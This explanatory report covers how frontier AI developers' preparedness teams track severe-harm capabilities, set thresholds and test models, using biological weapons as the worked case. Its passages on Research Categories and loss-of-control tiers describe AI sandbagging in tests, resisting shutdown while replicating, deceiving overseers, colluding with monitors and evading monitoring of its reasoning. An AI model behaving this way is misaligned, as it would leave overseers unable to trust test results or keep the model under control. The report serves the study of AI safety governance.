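# Preparedness teams at frontier AI developers: mandate, structure and the tracking of severe-harm capabilities

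## What a preparedness team does and how the first ones began

A preparedness team is the part of an AI company that works out whether the company's most capable models could help cause mass harm, and what must be in place before the company trains them further, uses them internally or releases them. OpenAI announced a team of that name in October 2023. Other developers do the same work under other names or divide it among several teams, so "preparedness function" is a useful general term for the people and procedures involved.

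Before a company releases a new AI model, someone has to judge whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for such decisions, sets a more exact test. A model meets it if it could give someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what that person could get from the tools available in 2021. A model that can work out why a beginner's experiment failed and fix it might meet this test, but one that only repeats textbook explanations does not, even if its answers look alarming. If a model meets the test, OpenAI may not release it until it has strong safeguards against misuse, and must also tighten the security around the model itself.

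In April 2025 OpenAI still judged that none of its models could pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. But it also found that, without safeguards, models such as deep research, its tool for long investigations on the web, were on the cusp of helping novices cause such harm, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

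### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models in existence. The companies that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) used "frontier" for highly capable models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

A threat model is a specific account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and which step an AI model would make easier. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, worked with biosecurity experts to determine which information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers would have to be to enable harm. On this view, a single harmful-sounding answer proves little, because an attacker often has to combine many correct ones.

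A developer uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, which is a described level of ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. The question about the novice describes one such threshold. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of severe harm from a capable model, such as training it to refuse, monitoring its use, limiting who can reach it or isolating it from other systems. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model and that describes the model's safety tests and their results. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2 before it had a preparedness team.

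### Four jobs

On 18 December 2023, OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which included a fairly detailed description of the new team's job. The team had four broad tasks: forecasting risks and choosing which ones to track, measuring what models can do, specifying safeguards, and advising decision-makers.

Forecasting matters because safeguards take time to build. A company has to start securing a model against theft before a test shows that the model is dangerous. But forecasting is hard. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the general trend of improvement is predictable but the arrival of any particular skill, including a dangerous one, is not (Amodei, 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). He compared this to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of gaining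 a rocket boost. OpenAI accordingly gave its team the standing task of looking beyond the listed risks for "unknown unknowns" and arguing for new categories when it found them.

To measure capability, the team tries to test the most dangerous version of a model that it knows how to make. OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) for the misuse in question, with no mitigations in place. It planned to repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. This testing is meant to make a negative result believable. Aleksander Madry, the team's first head, said in a December 2023 talk that anyone who declares a risk not yet real should have a very good basis for it (Madry, 2023, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*).

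Preparedness teams specify safeguards largely by coordinating with other groups. OpenAI expected its team to collect recommended mitigations from the groups that knew each area, such as security staff and alignment researchers, and put them in the team's reports. These mitigations included having the model refuse requests, removing material from training data, and releasing a model only to trusted users.

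The fourth job, advice, has the most obvious limits. In the 2023 design, the team sent a monthly report to OpenAI's leadership, the board and a new internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, which weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. The chief executive or a designee made the decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI stated that leadership could also decide without the advisory group's participation. The preparedness team could therefore warn the advisory group, leadership and the board, and ask for urgent handling, but it could not stop a release by itself.

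### Where the work stops and other teams' work starts

Madry described OpenAI's safety teams as covering a spectrum of risks. At one end, Safety Systems focused on bad people exploiting OpenAI's own products. At the other, Superalignment focused on bad AIs doing bad things to people. Preparedness covered the middle, which he summed up as bad people doing bad things with AI.

This is a good way to remember the difference, but it only loosely describes what the team did. One of the team's original subjects was whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help, which belongs at the Superalignment end of the spectrum. What each group produces is a more reliable way to distinguish them. Alignment researchers try to make models follow human intent, while a preparedness team tries to find out how much harm a model could do if it did not follow that intent, or if the intent were malicious,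 and what protection would be enough.

Content moderation deals with actual users. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, says that the company's platform safety teams write usage policies, monitor models in production and enforce the policies against users. It says that the preparedness team identifies, forecasts and quantifies frontier capabilities and potential catastrophic risks. The two kinds of work depend on each other, since observed misuse is evidence about risk and monitoring is one of the safeguards that a dangerous model needs.

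Information security staff protect the company's computers, as they would any valuable asset, along with the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They rely on preparedness work to know how much protection a given model needs. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a model had to have hardened security by the time it reached a "high" pre-mitigation risk rating, and the security team assessed the controls and put them in place. Policy staff deal with governments and with the rules that should apply to the whole industry. They can use a preparedness team's findings, but a finding about one model binds only the company that made the model.

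### Severe harm and the height of the bar

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic (2023) had used a similar scale in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined "catastrophic" risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic also required that an AI model directly cause the harm and that the harm would not have happened without it. The policy treated broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part as important but out of scope.

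Most of the harms people complain about in AI products, including fraud, biased answers, privacy breaches and harm to a single user, fall far below this bar unless they add up to a disaster. OpenAI says it sets the bar this high because the most severe risks should receive attention in proportion to their size, and notes that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. A high bar is also practical, because the remedies in these policies include withholding a finished product and halting development. A company that had to consider such steps for every kind of harm would either do little else or soon stop taking the procedure seriously.

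Because a preparedness team deals only with severe harms, it has less direct evidence to work with than a moderation team, which can count incidents and see whether the number falls. A preparedness team hopes the incidents it prepares for never happen, and OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. The team therefore has to infer what somebody might do with a model in the world from what the model can do in tests. Much of the disagreement about preparedness work is about that inference.

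### The beginnings in 2023

Testing for severe-harm capabilities began before the first preparedness teams. Outside experts tested GPT-4 on weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication before its release, when OpenAI did not yet have a team dedicated to this work. In a paper for the UK summit, OpenAI (2023) described how these experts put the same weapons-related questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. The model shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy, but the company concluded that access to GPT-4 was not sufficient on its own for someone to acquire such a weapon. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations group later became METR, tested whether early versions could replicate themselves and gather resources, and found them ineffective at it. A joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft approved the release.

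On 26 July 2023, days after leading developers had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, Anthropic reported that it had spent six months and more than 150 hours working with biosecurity experts, who probed its model through an interface without the usual monitoring. The experts found that current models could sometimes produce accurate, useful knowledge at an expert level, and that larger models did better. Anthropic thought the effect on a would-be attacker was probably small but growing fast, and could become a real risk within two to three years if nobody mitigated it. The company published few details because it considered them too sensitive, so outsiders could not check the forecast. It also announced that it was building up a research team for this kind of red teaming, which means attacking its own models to find their dangers.

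These exercises had no rule for what should follow from a bad result. METR, then called ARC Evals, supplied the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would have to stop deploying or scaling up until the protections improve. METR argued that a good policy specifies the dangerous capabilities that mark the limit, the protections the developer relies on, the tests that give early warning, the response if a model passes the limit (including a pause), and some way for others to verify that the developer is following the policy. METR hoped this would suit both people who feared AI and people who thought the fear premature, since development would stop only if tests found a problem.

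METR acknowledged that the science of testing was very new and that it could not promise tests that would catch the danger early without constant false alarms. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It also accepted that a developer might keep scaling because less careful rivals would not stop, provided the developer told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

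Anthropic published the first such policy, effective 19 September 2023, a week before METR's essay appeared, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. The policy set up AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Anthropic wrote that it was "building the airplane while flying it" because the higher levels described systems that did not yet exist. The policy has changed a good deal since then, and METR's *Published company policies* lists versions up to 3.4.

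OpenAI's announcement followed in October, shortly before the UK summit. In OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* the company introduced a team under Madry, the first of several people to lead it, that would "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks". It named four areas:

- individualised persuasion
- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
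- autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and adjust to new obstacles

The team was also to write and maintain a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which became the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it avoided the name Responsible Scaling Policy because capabilities can jump without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. But METR and Anthropic had defined "scaling" to include improvements that need no additional computing power, so the difference is smaller than the names suggest.

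OpenAI held a public contest alongside the launch, offering $25,000 in credits for its services to each of up to ten people who proposed plausible risks that the company might have missed. It received hundreds of entries, roughly 70% of which stressed that its models could make malicious people more persuasive. The company no longer tracks persuasion as a category under its 2025 framework.

### From two companies to an industry practice

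The practice spread through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies had accepted them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with firms from the Middle East, South Korea and China. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without mitigation, to go ahead with a model only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy it at all. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies chose their own thresholds.

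Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve developers had published a policy, while six of the twenty signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's policy covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious but mostly fall far short of harms that kill thousands of people. A published framework is therefore weak evidence that a company has staff who do the four jobs.

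Most of these developers have a preparedness function, or parts of one, without a team of that name. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team does the threat research. Its work began with a concern about biological risk, and in September 2025 the team was still making the case for that concern in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Amodei listed security, trust and safety, red teaming and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) as teams that had to hire quickly to meet the 2023 policy. A separate officer was responsible for compliance.

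## Choosing which capabilities to track and where the thresholds lie

No company can test for every way an AI model might cause a disaster, so OpenAI uses what it calls a holistic risk assessment to decide which risks to focus on. Its staff draw on internal research, outside academics and specialists, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government. If they conclude that a capability could lead to severe harm, they may make it a Tracked Category or a Research Category. OpenAI measures Tracked Categories in every deployment that its Preparedness Framework covers, and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a threshold. It studies Research Categories without holding models to fixed thresholds.

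Once OpenAI decides to track a capability, staff write a threat model for it, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves. Staff derive the thresholds from the threat model, then build or adopt tests that indicate when an AI model may have reached one.

### The five criteria

In April 2025 OpenAI published five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks the capability behind it. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing part of the list.

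A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to a severe harm. For example, a small group could use a model to correct its mistakes in growing a pathogen, and then release the pathogen. A tester can ask which of those steps the model would make easier. A general fear that "AI might destabilise society" does not meet this criterion because it includes no pathway.

A risk is measurable if OpenAI can test for abilities that closely track the potential for the harm. This requirement is practical, since a threshold has no effect if no test can show that a model has crossed it. But whether a risk meets the requirement depends on the state of testing, regardless of the size of the danger, so a risk that fails can be worse than the risks that pass.

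A risk counts as severe only if at least one plausible threat model in the area leads to harm on the scale described earlier.

An outcome is "net new" if people could not bring it about with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if it was previously impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. Otherwise the criterion would exclude almost everything, since governments have already built biological weapons and carried out large cyberattacks. A nerve agent made by one person with an introductory chemistry course would count as new, even though state laboratories have already made the same agent.

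Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable: people must feel it as soon as the event happens, or no feasible measure could prevent it from following. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the criteria, presented them as a way to find the risks the company should prepare for in advance. A company can respond late to a harm that builds slowly and can be reversed, but not to one like an epidemic.

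### Why biological weapons pass and persuasion does not

Biological weapons meet all five criteria fairly easily. The pathway is specific enough for OpenAI to divide it into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and test models on each with questions written by specialists. OpenAI estimates that a new agent as dangerous as those in the top US risk class could kill millions. An attack by someone with only basic training would be new, although the weapons are not. An infectious agent also keeps spreading after its release, and OpenAI notes that society has few safeguards against a new one. Biological weapons meet the measurability criterion least well, because a model's answers about laboratory work are only a proxy for what a beginner could achieve in a laboratory.

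In the December 2023 beta of the framework, OpenAI rated models on persuasion by the kind of human persuasion they could match at almost no cost. A model rated Low could produce content about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A Medium model could match an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A High model could match a "country-wide change agent", with dramatic effects on elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

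OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked capabilities in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. The company wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria but did not say which one it failed. Severity and irremediability are more likely reasons than measurability, because OpenAI had been rating models on persuasion. A manipulated election does great damage that is hard to count in deaths or dollars. An influence operation also takes time to work, and investigators can find it and shut it down in the meantime.

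OpenAI says it handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids using its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse, including influence operations. It argues that many of the remaining problems need solutions across society, and points to its work on technical standards and state laws for recording where online content came from. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework is meant to focus on catastrophic risks and is only part of the company's safety work.

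This answer is reasonable for a model that writes good op-eds but poor for one at the old Critical level. Content labels and public debate help only if people can weigh what they read, and a Critical model could by definition persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The harm could also be irremediable, because the people the model had persuaded would see nothing to put right. Those people might include the staff who test and supervise the model. Usage policies bind customers, so they do little if the model itself starts the manipulation. Misuse investigations generally begin after release.

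By its own criteria, OpenAI had a fair case for no longer tracking persuasion, since no published rating put a model near Critical in 2025 and medium was two levels below it. But its case for dropping persuasion from the framework altogether was weak, because it had created the Research Categories for risks that do not yet meet the criteria and did not put persuasion there.

Some of the old persuasion category survived under other names. In 2023 OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information) as part of persuasion. In the 2025 version, deception belongs to a Research Category on undermining safeguards, and social engineering to one on long-range autonomy. OpenAI therefore still studies whether a model could trick an employee during a cyberattack, but under this framework it no longer studies whether a model could change the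 minds of a whole population.

### From a scorecard to two thresholds

The 2023 beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI described them as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and admitted that the thresholds were speculative. It rated each category separately because abilities in different fields improve at different speeds, and a rise in any one category was enough to trigger the framework's rules.

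OpenAI planned to record two ratings for each category on a scorecard. The pre-mitigation rating described the model without safeguards, and the post-mitigation rating came from running the same tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation rating was medium or lower in every category, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

If a model rated high in cybersecurity before mitigation and medium afterwards, OpenAI could release it but had to strengthen security, because a thief might be able to strip the safeguards from a stolen copy. If the rating stayed at high after mitigation, OpenAI could keep developing the model but not release it. If it stayed at critical, OpenAI had to stop improving the model's capabilities but could keep working to make it safer.

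The 2025 version dropped the second round of tests, with OpenAI calling the approach flawed. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a weapons test, but its low score is weak evidence of what an attacker could get from it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. OpenAI now describes what the model can do in a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could come about and assesses the protection against each.

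This is a better method, because refusing more often no longer makes a model look less capable. But the 2023 rule was easier for an outsider to apply. Anyone who saw a post-mitigation rating of high knew that OpenAI had promised not to release the model. Under the 2025 version, the company judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The 2023 beta already allowed the release of highly capable models, though, if mitigations brought the rating down, and it suggested limiting access to trusted parties as one way to do so.

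OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no part in the team's work. Both remaining levels require the company to act. But the old levels gave outsiders an early sign that capabilities were rising. METR, for instance, could report that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached Medium because it could help experts plan the production of known biological threats. Now a model just short of High gets the same classification as one far below it, and readers have to work out the difference from the test results.

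In 2025, OpenAI split its 2023 autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, because OpenAI considered a hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities to be a distinct risk that needed its own tests. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories, because their threat models were not mature enough. The split made the measurements more precise but left replication without a threshold of its own. Under the 2023 framework, a model that could profitably survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction counted as critical, and OpenAI would have had to reduce that risk before developing the model further.

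Nuclear and radiological weapons also moved to the Research Categories. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, so it prioritizes them in its research. Much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, so the company cannot fully test its models for it outside a classified setting. Building one also involves large physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse questions about building such weapons.

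The easiest loss to overlook may be the standing search for "unknown unknowns", one of the five main elements of the beta framework. OpenAI now reviews its Tracked Categories periodically or when it learns something significant. That should work for risks somebody has already noticed, but it gives nobody the specific job of looking for unnoticed ones.

### High, Critical and the tools of 2021

A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, for example by letting more people carry out a known kind of attack. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires suitable security while it develops a High model, but other safeguards can wait until deployment if the main concern is what customers might do with the model. A Critical model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company has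 used it, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release.

In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be enough at Critical. For all three Tracked Categories, its rule was to halt further development until it had specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the new version, singled out this gap as important. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still promising a revision in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Two weeks later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

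Testers need a baseline to judge whether a model increases a risk. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI also uses 2021 as an example in its definition of "net new".

Comparing each model against a fixed baseline year prevents small gains from adding up unnoticed. Suppose each new model saves an attacker 10% of the time needed with the previous one. A tester who compares each model only with its predecessor will find a modest effect every time. After five models, the attacker needs about 41% less time than at the start, which only a comparison with the start will show.

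The drawback is that the baseline becomes less realistic every year. By 2026, an attacker whom OpenAI turned away could use another company's model, so a model might be rated High against the 2021 baseline while adding little to what is already available. OpenAI keeps the capability rating tied to 2021, but when judging safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create.

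Other developers use different baselines. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares against a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. For weapons of this kind, Google DeepMind's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, uses a baseline without generative AI. Two companies could therefore test the same model, agree on what it can do, and still reach different conclusions.

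### The Research Categories and promotion

OpenAI listed five Research Categories in 2025:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to complete something like a major cyberattack.
- Sandbagging is behaving differently in a test from how the model would behave in real use, so that the result is misleading.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation means surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, along with illegal acts that together cause severe harm.
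- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers, colluding with the models that monitor it, and planting weaknesses in safeguard code.
- The nuclear and radiological category covers help with making a radiological weapon, or with getting or developing a nuclear one undetected.

A capability has to meet all five criteria to become a Tracked Category. OpenAI periodically reviews the research on each capability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the evidence justifies recommending a change. Autonomous replication is the only capability for which OpenAI lists making it a Tracked Category as the potential response. For nuclear risks, OpenAI would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

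Promotion would make less sense for sandbagging and undermining safeguards, because neither is a route to mass harm in itself. They matter because they would make OpenAI's other findings unreliable. If a model sandbags, testers have to work around it or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. If a model can undermine safeguards and also has a High capability in a Tracked Category, OpenAI has to argue that the safeguards would still work despite that ability.

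*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that cybersecurity is the only Tracked Category in which a High rating triggers safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend). OpenAI's entry for long-range autonomy partly addresses this by calling for a report on such safeguards when a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category. But OpenAI lists the report only as a potential response, while the cybersecurity safeguards are required.

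### What other developers track

OpenAI's three Tracked Categories are close to an industry standard. METR compared twelve companies' policies in December 2025 and found that the most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Fewer companies covered autonomous replication, persuasion or models that deceive their developers.

| Developer | Policy version | Risk areas | Levels |
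|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | One threshold for each |
| Google DeepMind | Risk areas from version 3.0, September 2025, per METR | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Critical Capability Levels, plus lower tracked levels in some areas since version 3.1, April 2026 |
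| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of December 2025, per METR | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Moderate, high and critical |

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how people use a model. It applies to systems that are capable of some subterfuge, that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore meet the threshold at a company that lets it run much of the research, but not meet it elsewhere. Anthropic is concerned about automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons as well as in AI, but for now it tests only AI research. It considers this easier to assess, and thinks that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threat models in version 2.2.

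Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm if no mitigations were in place. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened these definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment and mitigation process once a risk is significant but not yet critical. OpenAI had removed its own intermediate level, called medium, a year earlier. A model could reach that level and still be released, whereas reaching a Tracked Capability Level requires assessment and mitigation.

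Meta sets its thresholds by working backwards from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills. It then writes threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome, such as one in which a small group of these people can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. A model reaches the critical threshold if it would uniquely enable one of these scenarios, and Meta says it will stop development if it cannot mitigate the risk. The high and moderate thresholds depend on how much the model would help bring a scenario about. This method keeps the tests close to real harm, but it covers only the outcomes that Meta has imagined. METR's list of Meta's risk areas includes neither persuasion nor loss of control.

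### Manipulation and loss of control return

OpenAI returned to persuasion in May 2026 in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework explains how the company meets the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian law, both of which define the risks more broadly than OpenAI's own definitions. It covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference, which is close to what OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier.

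OpenAI has brought manipulation back only in part. It describes its approach as exploratory and still thinks monitoring after deployment may work better than testing before it. The EU code, in the passage METR quotes, calls for measurable risk tiers for every systemic risk a company identifies, including at least one tier the model has not reached. OpenAI's public document sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation.

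OpenAI went further on loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. At the lowest tier, a model may subtly underperform in a test when someone instructs it to. At the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection across various tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the highest tier, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. Much of this overlaps with sandbagging, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, which are Research Categories without thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory too, except where they concern self-improvement. It also kept the two documents separate, so the return of manipulation did not make it a Tracked Category again. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most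 serious risks.

All of these lists consist of dangers that somebody has already thought of. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed thresholds that would not depend on such a list, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing successive levels of general capability. OpenAI considered perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the most promising basis for those levels, alongside other tests. A general measure might give warning of a risk that no category covers. However, it could not show whether the model was more likely to help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, so a preparedness team would still need threat models to decide which safeguards to build.

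## Measuring capability, with biological weapons as the worked case

Once a team has set a threshold, it has to find out whether a model has reached it. For biological weapons, giving a beginner the model and seeing whether they can make a weapon would be too dangerous. Teams instead use safer tasks, such as virology questions, planning exercises and harmless laboratory work, to judge how much the model could help. Biology is a useful example because the evidence ranges from automated question sets to a randomised trial in a working laboratory.

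### The procedure at OpenAI

OpenAI first decides whether a model needs testing. Its Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the resulting risk. That includes every frontier model the company plans to release, and any agent for internal use only that is a substantial advance. It can also include an old model under new conditions. For example, if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model or publishes its weights, people may be able to do things with it that they could not do when the company first tested it. Smaller models derived from one that fell short of High normally need no extra safeguards, unless there is reason to think their abilities have grown a lot. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. If forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before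 its release, staff also test a checkpoint, which is a copy saved partway through development.

Staff then prepare a version of the model for testing. Its rate of safety refusals on the relevant questions must be negligible, because refusals would hide its capabilities. This may mean making a separate variant. Anthropic calls its equivalent a "helpful-only" version.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. OpenAI uses the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Testers try to approximate what the attacker in the threat model could get out of the model, so the right amount of effort depends on that attacker's access. If OpenAI planned to publish a model's weights, for example, attackers could train the model further, so testers would have to do the same.

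Every covered model then goes through what OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests of proxies, tasks that resemble some part of the dangerous one. OpenAI relies on automation because it now releases models too often to run a long study for each. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. A team that set the score afterwards, with a launch date approaching, could choose one that the model just missed. In biology, the tests cover information from the five stages of making a weapon and whether the model can work directly with relevant tools, for instance by placing orders online.

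Deep dives check the automated results against better evidence that takes longer to collect. They can include red teaming by human experts, assessments by outside testers and wet-lab studies, in which people handle real cells and chemicals. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes studies of human performance as expensive, slow and ethically constrained, and concludes that they cannot replace automated tests. OpenAI therefore does not run deep dives for every model, but the Safety Advisory Group can ask for one when it needs more evidence.

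Staff compile the automated results in the Capabilities Report and note anything that should affect their interpretation. The advisory group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or recommend a deep dive. No formula turns scores into a rating. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgement that also considers how sound the tests were.

### Why a low score proves more than a high one

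Hard troubleshooting questions can measure an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for guiding a beginner through making a pathogen. Suppose anyone who could give that guidance could also answer at least 60% of a set of these questions. A model that answers only 30% could not guide the beginner. A model that answers 90% might be able to, but it might also fail at things the questions don't test, such as noticing what the beginner forgot to mention or keeping a plan consistent over several weeks.

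OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not show that it has. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 applies the same reasoning to a test of biological sequence design, which it calls a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator.

Testers can rule out a capability only if their test measures something an attacker needs and they get close to the model's best performance. If a model scores 30% only because the testers used poor tools, the score is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could get from it.

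This method worked well while models scored low, because staff could run a few automated tests and stop there. Once a model passes the tests, the team has to either commission slower studies or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Developers have increasingly chosen the latter, at least for known weapons.

### The thresholds and the precautionary ratings

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat.

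A model can reach Critical in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the top US risk class. Or it could be connected to tools and equipment and complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. A model unusually good at chemistry but ordinary at biology might therefore get too little scrutiny.

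In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as High in this category as a precaution. Three months earlier, it had written that none of its models could pose severe risks in biology. OpenAI later said it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence.

Anthropic's May 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, along with expert red teaming and several sets of virology tasks. Anthropic could not rule out from these results that Opus 4 provided enough uplift to require its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

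Anthropic's policy now has two thresholds for these weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High threshold, and CB-2 resembles the first route to its Critical threshold.

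In 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 (June), Claude Opus 5 (July) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reported the Opus 5 decision in that model's system card. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Treating a model as having these capabilities does not mean that testing has confirmed them. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1.

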